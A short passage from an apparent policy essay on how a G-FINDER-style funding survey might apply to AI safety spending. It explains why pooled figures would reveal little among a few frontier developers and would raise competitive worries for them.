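Two of the survey's advantages would be hard to reproduce for AI. It is fairly easy to tell whether a vaccine is for malaria, but a tool that judges AI-written code can serve both safety and capability. A company also risks little by revealing what it spends on a disease with few paying customers. AI developers do much of their safety research on their most valuable products, so they would worry about revealing details to rivals.

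G-FINDER combines companies' figures in its published data. With many companies, this hides each one's spending but still shows which diseases lack money, which is what donors most want to know. Combining figures would not work for a handful of frontier developers. If developers A, B and C reported a combined 120 units of safety compute, C could subtract its own 20 and learn that the other two had spent 100 in total, but not which of them was falling short. The public would learn only the combined figure. To divide the cost of safety research, developers would have to agree to publish each company's figure, or at least trust an auditor to compare the figures in private.
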